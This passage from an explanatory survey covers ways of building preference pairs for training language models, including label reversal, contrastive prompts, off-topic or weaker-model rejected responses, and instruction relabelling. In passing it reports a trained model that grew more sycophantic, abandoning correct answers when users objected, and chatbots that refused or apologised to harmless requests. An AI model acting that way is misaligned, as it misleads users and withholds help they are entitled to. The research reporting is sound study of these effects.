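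*Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) measured how much such swaps affect a model's predictions. The models saw four of a user's earlier comparisons as text and then predicted which of two new responses the user would prefer. As described earlier, the researchers kept only those label reversals that, under the dataset's rules, also reversed the correct answer for the new pair. They also used only cases that the model had initially got right. The *flip rate* is the share of these predictions that changed after the reversal:

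$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} \big(\text{share of valid reversals that changed prediction } j\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of initially correct cases that have at least one valid reversal. A model that followed the labels perfectly would score 100%, but the average was 14.05%. In most cases, the models made the same prediction even though the user's choices now indicated the opposite preference.

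The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, adding the examples raised accuracy on the training data from about 49% to between 97% and 99.8%, but accuracy on new data was only 52% to 53%. The researchers suggest that the models picked up shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, instead of learning which responses the user had chosen. Telling one model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. Its flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset and fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

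The near-chance accuracy also limits what the flip rate can show. A model that ignored the user's preferences would still get about half of the balanced cases right by luck, and it would not change those predictions when the labels were reversed. We would therefore expect a low flip rate from models that had failed to learn the task. The models were small, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and the users were simulated. The result doesn't show how a capable model would respond to reversed examples, or to an opposite instruction stated in words. It also doesn't show that reversed labels are incorrect, since the researchers had selected reversals whose correct answer they knew.

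The researchers' own method, P-TTT, had an average flip rate of 77.81%. It uses the examples to make a temporary change to some of the model's weights, moving them in one direction for chosen responses and in the other for rejected ones. Let $M_0$ be the first response's lead before this change, and $\Delta$ the amount that the user's examples add to it. In a simplified version of the model, the paper proves that reversing every example label turns $\Delta$ into $-\Delta$:

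$$M_{\text{original}} = M_0 + \Delta, \qquad M_{\text{reversed}} = M_0 - \Delta$$

The two leads have opposite signs only if $|\Delta| > |M_0|$. So even a model that responds to the labels with perfect symmetry will keep its prediction when the general lead is larger than the user's influence. The condition for reversing a label by hand has the same form, with shared quality in place of $M_0$. This may explain part of the gap between 77.81% and 100%, although the experiment often reversed only some of the labels.

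A higher flip rate isn't always better, either. The test includes only cases where the prediction should change, so a model that changed its prediction after every reversal would get a perfect score. That model would also switch from a true explanation to a false one just because the user changed their mind about length. A fuller test would include pairs like A and C, where the prediction should stay the same.

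Other training methods may make models more responsive to examples. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on prompts with up to 16 example comparisons. They then reversed varying shares of the example labels and checked whether predictions about moral dilemmas shifted in proportion. Their reward model's predictions followed the share of reversed labels more closely than those of a model judge that wrote out its verdicts.

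## Does asking a model for a bad answer give a sound rejected response?

Label reversal starts from two finished responses. A developer can instead choose the labels first, by asking a model for one good answer and one bad answer and marking them as chosen and rejected without reading either. Training on such pairs can work well, but the "bad" answer is often bad in several ways, and sometimes it isn't bad at all. Instead of asking for a bad answer, developers can also use a good answer to a slightly different question, or an ordinary answer from a weaker model, as the rejected response.

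### Prompts that differ by a word or two

Yang and colleagues tried contrastive prompts on three tasks: replying harmlessly in conversations full of offensive text, giving helpful advice, and outlining a story from its premise. Their method, RLCD, puts a short description of the reply in parentheses before the assistant's turn, as in the earlier example of harmless and harmful responses. A LLaMA model continues both the positive and the negative prompt. They train a reward model on the resulting pairs, then use it to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning.

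Each task had about 40,000 conversations or premises. For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and drew one pair at random each time. They also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns to sharpen the contrast, so a prompt for a harmless reply described the earlier replies as harmful.

Some pairs of descriptions invert several qualities at once. In one pair, the positive prompt is for a "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" and the negative prompt is for an "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response". These are contraries, since a helpful but dishonest reply fits neither. If the two replies differ in all three qualities, you can't tell from the label which quality mattered.

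### How often are these labels right?

A model may not produce the kind of response its prompt asks for. To analyse this, Yang and colleagues assume that an attribute of the response, such as harmlessness, follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the prompt. Measured in standard deviations, the attribute is drawn from $N(\mu_+, 1)$ for the chosen response and from $N(\mu_-, 1)$ for the rejected one.

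The label is correct when the chosen response has the higher value. The difference between the two values is also normally distributed, with mean $\Delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ and variance $1 + 1 = 2$. The probability that this difference is positive is therefore

$$P(\text{label correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the prompts make no difference, $\Delta$ is 0 and half the labels are correct. With a gap of 3 standard deviations, about 98% are correct.

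Yang and colleagues checked the real labels by training a separate reward model on human preferences and counting how often it agreed with the labels. Running the formula backwards on each result gives the implied gap. The last column shows the same check for labels from AI feedback.

| Model that made the data | Task | RLCD labels correct | Implied gap $\Delta$ | AI feedback labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
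| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 54% | 0.14 | 44% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | Helpfulness | 68% | 0.66 | 56% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | Harmlessness | 60% | 0.36 | 46% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | Helpfulness | 74% | 0.91 | 66% |

These gaps are small. Even in the best case, about a quarter of the "unhelpful" responses were more helpful than their "helpful" partners. But the reward model that checked the labels makes mistakes, which pull the measured accuracy towards 50%. If the reward model were right 75% of the time and its errors were unrelated to the labels, a measured accuracy of 68% would mean that 86% of the labels were correct, and the gap would be about 1.5 instead of 0.66.

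The same assumptions show which labels are likely to be wrong. Among pairs whose values differ by exactly $d$, the normal densities for a correct and an incorrect label have the ratio $e^{\Delta d}$, so

$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{difference } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta d}} = \sigma(\Delta d)$$

This is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With the 7-billion-parameter model's gap of 0.66 for helpfulness, a label is correct 88% of the time when the responses differ by 3 standard deviations, but only 52% of the time when they differ by 0.1. Yang and colleagues' simulation used a gap of 3, and labels on pairs that differed by at most 0.2 were correct 57.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a judge whose errors were as large as the natural variation between responses. The advantage on close pairs therefore depends on a much larger gap than the measured accuracies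 imply.

### Prompt labels against a model judge

Yang and colleagues trained chatbots on data from both LLaMA models, always starting from the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 then compared 1,000 pairs of outputs for each test. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the RLCD chatbot.

| RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, data from the 7-billion model | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
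| AI feedback, data from the 30-billion model | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| RLCD pairs relabeled by a judge, 7-billion model | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| RLCD pairs relabeled by a judge, 30-billion model | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

The relabeling test is the more informative one because both chatbots learned from the same responses and only the labels differed. The smaller model was much better at writing a good and a bad response than at telling them apart. With the larger model, the judge's labels were about as good as the prompt-based labels for harmlessness and helpfulness, and clearly better for outlines. But in 200 comparisons per test, human readers rated RLCD's outputs as good as or better than those from AI feedback on every task, even with data from the larger model. Judges have improved greatly since 2023, so a developer today has less reason to trust prompt-based labels over those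 from a judge that reads both responses.

Other comparisons suggest that the rejected responses mattered. Yang and colleagues trained a chatbot to imitate only the smaller model's chosen responses, and GPT-4 preferred the RLCD chatbot to it 69.7% of the time for harmlessness and 89.5% for helpfulness. They also tested a version of AI feedback that used the positive prompt to generate both responses. RLCD still won by about as much as before, so the positive prompt alone doesn't explain the result.

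RLCD's reward models were less impressive. On 2,000 pairs labeled by people, they agreed with the human choice 64.4% and 66.7% of the time for helpfulness, but only 52.4% and 55.9% for harmlessness, where guessing would score 50%. The reward model trained on the smaller judge's harmlessness labels did worse than guessing, agreeing just 35.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small judge asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. Some of the judge's instructions also called for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

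Worked examples in the prompt raised the reward model's agreement with the larger judge to 57.0%. GPT-4 rated the resulting chatbot more harmless than RLCD's in 57.9% of comparisons but less helpful in 56.9%. The chatbot had learned to apologise and say it wasn't sure how to help, even to a user who had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta.

Two things might explain how a reward model near chance could produce a more harmless chatbot. Yang and colleagues point out that the human labels may contain errors. The reward model may also have recognised a few kinds of safe reply, which is enough to steer training even if it can't rank two ordinary replies. The RLCD chatbot trained on the smaller model's data did give repetitive refusals, and only 42.5% of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 77.2% for AI feedback.

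### What else the label teaches

A model can learn a surface difference between chosen and rejected responses as a shortcut for telling them apart. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) derives how well such a difference predicts the label when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. The same derivation applies when one model writes both under different prompts.

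Suppose a feature, such as opening with "Sorry", appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones. Someone who always picks the response with the feature, and guesses when both or neither have it, will be right with probability

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones open with "Sorry", a rule that picks the response opening with "Sorry", and guesses when both or neither do, finds the chosen response 60% of the time. More data doesn't change this, because the difference between the two shares stays the same. In the harmlessness data from the smaller LLaMA model, the measured label accuracy was 54%. A feature that appeared just 8 percentage points more often in chosen responses would have predicted those labels as well as the human-trained reward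 model did.

Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with politeness. When the descriptions mentioned it, the chatbot quickly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many of those mentions. They also tried descriptions that asked for harmlessness but not helpfulness. GPT-4 judged the resulting chatbot more harmless than the one trained on AI feedback 80.3% of the time. However, the chatbot often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything harmful.

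Length may be another shortcut. With data from the smaller model, RLCD's helpful replies averaged 118 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 35 for AI feedback and 79 for the untrained model. Its story outlines averaged 116 tokens, compared with 55 for AI feedback. Yang and colleagues argue that longer replies may be more helpful, and some of them were. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLCD chatbot gave a full paragraph, while the chatbot trained only to imitate chosen responses answered "The light bulb." But the paragraph also wrongly credited Edison with inventing the video camera.

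Human and model judges both tend to favor long answers, so these comparisons can't separate usefulness from length. But length can't be the whole explanation, because with data from the larger model, RLCD's outlines were again longer (139 tokens to 89) and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones.

### A good answer to a different question

Another way to get a rejected response is to ask for a good answer to a different question. For "Explain photosynthesis briefly", the rejected response could be a brief, accurate explanation of how plants absorb water. Yang and colleagues did something like this for story outlines, with one negative prompt that made the model introduce its outline as "on a slightly different topic".

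Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used this approach at Meta to train a model judge. They started with 20,582 reasoning questions from real users and had a Mixtral model write an ordinary answer to each. They then showed the model each question with its answer and asked for "a modified instruction that is highly relevant but not semantically identical". The prompt also asked for a high-quality answer to the modified instruction that would not be a good answer to the original. They used this second answer as the rejected response.

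The judge had to explain its verdicts, so the researchers needed explanations to train on. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgments and kept one whose verdict matched the manufactured label. If none matched, they dropped the pair. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct on the kept judgments, then used the improved judge to write judgments for the next round.

After five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench, which tests whether judges pick the better of two responses, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. A judge trained similarly on human labels scored 87.0. The score on difficult chat questions rose from 58.9 to 84.2, while the score on easy ones fell from 97.6 to 96.6.

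Wang and colleagues also tested the more obvious method of asking a model for a bad answer to the original question. With the same questions and one round of training, this raised the score from 75.4 to 80.7, while using modified questions raised it to 83.8.

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches to train judges that are less biased by style. For the off-topic pairs, GPT-4 wrote a similar instruction whose correct answer would look like a correct answer to the original but wouldn't be one. GPT-4 then answered the new instruction, and its answer became the rejected response. The chosen response came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. The rejected response was therefore usually the more polished one, so the common shortcut of preferring polish would favor the wrong response.

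For the other pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a convincing answer with a particular kind of fault, such as a false fact, a missing part or irrelevant material. The prompt's example is a description of the kookaburra that is accurate except that it calls the bird native to Korea. GPT-4 then checked that each answer was wrong. Park and colleagues chose this approach after finding it hard to get GPT-4 to write wrong answers that both appealed to a named bias and were suitably difficult.

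They discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right. Together with the other checks, this removed about 60% of the data and left 3,062 off-topic pairs and 5,442 pairs with faulty answers. They added these to 268,000 ordinary preference examples and trained a judge based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table shows its accuracy on three benchmarks with and without each kind of pair.

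| Added pairs | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Faulty answers only | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Off-topic answers only | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The off-topic pairs helped mainly on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can reject appealing responses that don't follow the instruction. Some of the responses in LLMBar are off-topic answers made by nearly the same method, so a large gain there is unsurprising. RewardBench also includes LLMBar questions, which may have helped Wang and colleagues' modified questions do better than their deliberately bad answers. The faulty answers improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, though there were also more of them.

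### Why the wrong question can give a better pair

A request for a bad answer doesn't specify how the answer should be bad. The model might write something wrong, rude, low-effort and short, and a reward model could tell that from a good answer by length or tone alone. A good answer to a different question is more likely to match the chosen response in fluency, tone and effort. The two responses then differ mainly in whether they address the user's request, so the reward model has to compare each response with the prompt.

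Park and colleagues' faulty answers have a similar effect, though they are produced differently. The prompt names one kind of fault and asks the model to make everything else convincing. A false statement in an otherwise good description of the kookaburra tests the judge's knowledge, whereas a careless, rambling description might test only its preference for good prose. This may explain why these faulty answers were so useful, even though Wang and colleagues' simple requests for bad answers came second.

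An instruction and its opposite can both be reasonable requests. "Explain photosynthesis at length" is the opposite of "Explain photosynthesis briefly", and also a slightly different question. A model can answer both well, and the long answer is a sound rejected response to the request for a short one. "Give an unhelpful answer" is harder to turn into a good pair because unhelpfulness is a fault in almost any answer. Developers therefore have the most reason to change the question, rather than ask for a bad answer, when they want to teach a quality that every reader wants.

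An answer to a different question can still be a good answer to the original. One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses reach 35% with the same working, but the chosen one calls it a percentage difference and the rejected one calls it a percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200. The judge's written explanation identifies no error in either response and prefers the chosen one because "percentage difference" is the more specific term. The check on the judge's verdict didn't catch this faulty pair, since a judge that makes 15 attempts may produce some reason to agree with the label.

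The risk is greatest when the modified instruction only adds a requirement. Let $S(x)$ be the set of responses that satisfy the original instruction $x$, and $S(x')$ the set that satisfies the modified one. If $x'$ is $x$ with an extra condition, then

$$S(x') \subseteq S(x)$$

and every response that satisfies the new instruction also satisfies the old one. A good answer to "Explain photosynthesis with an example" is a good answer to "Explain photosynthesis", and may be the better one. Broad requests such as "write a poem" are especially risky, because most modifications of them just add a condition.

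Park and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether the two instructions asked for the same thing, but the photosynthesis pair would pass this check, since only one of its instructions asks for an example. For their faulty answers, they used a more direct check of whether the response itself was wrong. The equivalent for off-topic pairs would be to show a judge the original instruction and the rejected response, and ask whether the response is acceptable. This uses a judge again, but for an easier task than ranking two similar responses.

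Rejecting polished answers can also create a new bias. Park and colleagues warn that their data pushes judges in the opposite direction and should only supplement ordinary preference data. When they used it to adjust an existing reward model, accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy fell from 91.7% to 58.3% on a small set of cases where a familiar saying or fact makes a wrong answer attractive.

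### An ordinary answer from a weaker model

Another method gives the same prompt to a larger and a smaller model and labels the smaller model's response as rejected, so it needs no opposite instruction. Geng and colleagues based this rule on their *delta learning hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a preference pair can improve a model even if the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as it is better than the rejected one.

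The experiment with bold headings showed this for a feature that is easy to count. To test whether it also holds for general ability, the researchers took an existing preference dataset, removed every response from models about as strong as the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 or stronger, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the rest. Imitating the chosen responses lowered the model's average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, but training on the pairs with DPO raised it to 64.5. The difference between the chosen and rejected responses was therefore informative even though the chosen responses were poor examples to copy.

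In the Tülu 3 test, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.2 on the 11 benchmarks before preference training. The table shows its average after training on each set of pairs.

| Chosen over rejected | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
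| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs, labeled by GPT-4o | Several models, most of them much stronger | 63.0 |

Even the smallest pair of models helped, although its chosen responses came from a model that scored 11.4 points below the one being trained. The size rule's labels were also fairly accurate. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels for the best pair, which would correspond to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations in the normal model above. That is larger than any gap implied for RLCD, though a different model checked RLCD's labels. Replacing the size labels with GPT-4o's gave an average of 62.9, which was no improvement overall.

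Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, larger differences in quality helped only up to a point, and preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response and less on the rejected one. But *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that completions that no longer helped its reasoning model provided a useful signal when paired with even worse ones.

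Geng and colleagues explain why weak pairs can work with a simpler problem, in which a model sorts points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the ideal one, $\theta^*$. A student model learns to prefer the stronger teacher's labels, $\theta_c$, to the weaker teacher's, $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student along

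$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Subtraction cancels whatever the teachers have in common, including shared errors. Because the stronger teacher points closer to $\theta^*$, the difference points partly towards $\theta^*$ too, even if neither teacher is good. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. Training can improve the student if

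$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

Here $N$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches the ideal. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, $N$ is usually close to zero in high dimensions. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

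### What the smaller model brings with it

Any two language models differ in consistent ways. One may write longer answers, use more headings or agree with users more often, and these differences recur across the dataset. Curci and colleagues looked for these patterns in pairs made by the size rule. The larger model's response was longer in 82% of pairs from two Qwen models and 87% of pairs from two Gemma models, compared with 55% in a dataset made by many models and a judge. Pairs from OLMo 2 models did not show this length pattern. But on maths questions, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, could still often distinguish chosen from rejected responses for two OLMo 2 models. For another pair of models, it separated them perfectly.

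Curci and colleagues got much worse training results than Geng and colleagues. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 percentage points from the judged dataset, but lost 0.1 points when single pairs of models wrote new responses to the same prompts. During training, the models also learned to predict the size labels more accurately than the judged labels, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but Curci and colleagues didn't remove the surface differences to see whether performance recovered. The two groups trained different models on different prompts, and either difference may explain the disagreement. Given that disagreement, a developer can't assume the Tülu 3 result will carry over.

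Using more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and, for each prompt, drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one, so the chosen responses didn't all share one model's habits. Three of the four models they trained improved more than with a single pair of models, though less than with the judged data. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, for instance, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8.

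Some differences don't show in the responses. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. In nearly half of the training pairs, the preferred response came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger Qwen model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. With the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%.

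The training data contained almost nothing that would teach this behaviour directly. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 examples, and the assistant did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. Removing the 60,000 examples most closely associated with the behaviour made little difference. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses raised the rate of the behaviour less than half as much as preference training did, which suggests that the model learned mostly from the contrast between the two Qwen models.

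Geng and colleagues found that preferring the weaker model's responses lowers benchmark scores, so reversing the labels is not a practical fix. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models that give in to users at similar rates, and suggest that a developer could do this by having a judge select responses from a large pool of models. Olmo 3's other main set of pairs came from such a pool, and training on that set alone raised the rate by less than half as much as training on the full data.

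## Can a failed response be made a success by rewriting the instruction?

Contrastive prompts tell a model to fail on purpose, whereas instruction relabelling takes an unintended failure and rewrites the instruction so that the response satisfies it. A developer can invert the requirement that the response missed, drop it, or find a different request that the response fulfils.

### From missed goals to reached ones

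The idea comes from reinforcement learning. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns little except that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot. The method stores each attempt with its original goal and again with a goal that it reached.

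"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tests relabelling on a simple game in which an agent flips one bit at a time to turn one string of bits into another. Every step earns a reward of −1 until the strings match. With long strings the agent almost never succeeds by chance, so all its attempts look equally bad. A standard algorithm could solve the game with strings of up to 13 bits, and adding relabelled attempts raised the limit to 50 bits.

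The method needs a rule $m$ that takes any final state $s$ and returns a goal that $s$ satisfies. If $f_g(s) = 1$ means that $s$ satisfies goal $g$, the requirement is

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

For a hockey puck, $m$ returns the puck's position. Andrychowicz and colleagues consider this assumption easy to meet, but it is harder to meet with text. A response has many properties, and someone has to find an instruction that it satisfies and that a user might give. Changing the instruction can also change what readers want from a response in ways nobody wrote down, whereas moving the net doesn't change how the puck slides.

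### Training on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using only two instructions. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a question under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem".
2. A script compares the final answer with the known solution.
3. If the answer is right, the instruction stays the same. If it is wrong, the script replaces the instruction with "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
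4. The model trains to produce the same answer from the question and the updated instruction.

They write the relabelling function as

$$\phi = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the answer fits the instruction } p \\ \neg p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\neg p$ is the other instruction. Every answer is either right or wrong, so the new instruction always fits.

The researchers also added a contrastive loss. Let $P_{ik}$ be the log probability of answer $i$ given the question and instruction from example $k$. The loss is

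$$-\sum_i \log \frac{e^{P_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{P_{ik}}}$$

which makes each answer more likely under its own question and instruction than under the others in the batch.

They tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. In one task, people swap balls and the model must work out who ends up with which. Ten tasks were multiple choice. They trained FLAN-T5-large, a small model from 2022, and compared the method with three others. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the model received a reward of 1 for each right answer. Final-Answer RL trained the model to imitate its own right answers and discarded the wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning used the correct solution to every training question. The table shows accuracy on some of the tasks and the average over all 12.

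| Task | Untrained | PPO | Right answers only | With relabelled wrong answers | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 objects | 29.3% | 35.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tracking 5 objects | 15.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 61.2% | 17.0% |
| Tracking 7 objects | 6.6% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 42.6% | 13.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7% | 11.0% | 66.7% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Penguins in a table | 46.7% | 50.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
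| Word sorting | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 24.7% |
| Average of 12 tasks | 26.8% | 34.7% | 56.2% | 67.7% | 64.1% |

The comparison with Final-Answer RL is the most informative, because that method used the same code and settings and differed only in discarding wrong answers. Keeping and relabelling them raised the average by 11.5 percentage points. About three quarters of this gain came from three tasks: tracking five objects, tracking seven objects and recognising shapes. The average gain on the other nine tasks was 4 points.

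### What a wrong answer teaches about right ones

In a multiple-choice question with $k$ equally likely options, a right answer identifies the solution and a wrong one rules out a single option. Measured in bits, they provide

$$\log_2 k \quad \text{and} \quad \log_2 \frac{k}{k-1}$$

With seven options, a right answer provides 2.81 bits of information and a wrong one only 0.22. But the untrained model got only 6.6% of the seven-object questions right, so it gave about 14 wrong answers for every right one. Fourteen wrong answers to different questions provide 3.1 bits in total, slightly more than one right answer. Discarding wrong answers therefore wastes a lot of information when right answers are rare.

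Word sorting has no list of answers to choose from. Almost any sequence of words is wrong, so a wrong answer rules out very little, and relabelling did no better than using right answers alone.

The model also has to connect the two instructions. Training it to give a wrong answer when asked for one doesn't directly make that answer less likely when the user asks for a correct one. The model might make the connection because it has already learned what "correct" and "wrong" mean. The contrastive loss might also help, although most of its comparisons are between different questions because the batches are random. Zhang and colleagues tested removing several other parts of the method but not this loss, so its contribution is unknown.

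*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) tested a similar label on software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on websites or with other tools. Ding trained models on thousands of failed runs, with or without a note that the attempt had failed. The note raised success rates by only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. A web task can fail in many ways, so knowing that one attempt failed reveals little about how to succeed.

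### Inverting the requirements that a response missed

Many instructions contain several requirements, and a response may meet only some of them. *Reverse Preference Optimization* (RPO) inverts the ones it misses. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an example with six requirements, A to F, and two responses. The first response meets A, B, C and D, and the second meets D, E and F.

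| Instruction | First response meets | Second response meets | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D (4) | D, E, F (3) | 1 |
| A, B, C, D, not E, not F | All six | D only (1) | 5 |

A developer who counts the requirements each response meets would choose the first response under the original instruction. But the second response is better on E and F, so the pair could teach the model to break those requirements. After the inversion, the first response is at least as good as the second on every requirement, and its lead grows from 1 to 5.

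The same two responses can produce another pair. If A, B and C are inverted, the second response meets every requirement and the first meets only D. Huang and colleagues use both pairs, so the model learns from each requirement and its opposite. They can also use responses that originally tie. If one meets A, B and C and the other meets D, E and F, inverting the requirements that one of them missed gives that response a lead of 6, because it then meets all six and the other meets none.

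Training uses the DPO loss with an added margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r) - \gamma g\big)$$

Here $s$ is the DPO score under the rewritten instruction, $g$ is the number of requirements on which the responses differ, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Pairs that differ on more requirements therefore need a larger gap in score.

For the training data, GPT-4o-mini expanded descriptions of real custom chatbots into 30,000 system prompts, each with a set of requirements. The researchers used a subset in simulated conversations of up to five turns. At each turn, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote five responses, and GPT-4o-mini judged them against each requirement. The table shows average scores on SysBench and Multi-IF, two tests of instruction following in conversations. SysBench tests system prompts and is more similar to the training data.

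| Model | SysBench: untrained | DPO | RPO | Multi-IF: untrained | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

For the smaller Llama model, RPO beat DPO by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF.

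### How much of the gain comes from inversion?

RPO used 20,000 pairs and DPO used 5,000, because inversion produces more pairs from the same responses. When both methods used 5,000 pairs, the RPO model still satisfied every requirement in 70.9% of SysBench instructions, compared with 66.7% for DPO, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain.

Removing the margin by setting $\gamma$ to zero cut RPO's lead over DPO from 4.6 to 2.9 points on SysBench and from 2.5 to 1.5 points on Multi-IF. More than a third of each lead may therefore come from the margin, which a developer could use without inverting any instructions.

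Huang and colleagues also trained on sets of 5,000 pairs that differed in how many more requirements the chosen response met than the rejected one. The trained models fully satisfied 67.7% of SysBench instructions when the lead was one requirement, 70.3% when it was two and 69.9% when it was three or more, so leads larger than two brought no clear further benefit on this test. Huang and colleagues suggest that small leads are more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, since one wrong judgment can erase a lead of one.

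Inversion also produces good pairs from few responses. Without it, sampling five responses gave a pair whose chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one on every requirement only 63% of the time. A response that met every requirement was available in 59% of cases with fewer than five requirements, but only 23% of cases with five or more. RPO's rate is 100% on both measures, assuming every inversion is correct.

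### When is an inverted requirement sound?

To test this assumption, Huang and colleagues had annotators check 500 inverted requirements. The annotators rated 85.2% as perfect, 4.0% as slightly wrong but acceptable and 8.4% as unacceptable. The other 2.4% came from requirements that can't be inverted, such as "The target audience is high school girls". If errors are independent, at these rates an instruction with two inverted requirements would contain at least one unusable inversion about 20% of the time.

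A sound inversion logically negates the original requirement, so every response meets exactly one of the two. The chosen response, which failed the original requirement, therefore meets the new one, and a rejected response that met the original fails the new one. The table shows some of the paper's inversions.

| Original requirement | Inversion | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200 words | More than 200 words | None |
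| At least three reasons | At most three reasons | Three reasons meet both |
| End with an exclamation mark | End with a period | A question mark meets neither |
| Encourage users who mention failed attempts | Criticise them | A neutral reply meets neither |
| Include a metaphor | Include a specific description | A response can meet both or neither |

The mistake in negating "at least three" comes from the researchers' prompt, which recommends "at most three" and rejects the correct answer, "at most twice". It does little harm, because a chosen response with two reasons still complies. But a rejected response with exactly three reasons also complies, and in that case $g$ counts a difference in compliance that no longer exists.

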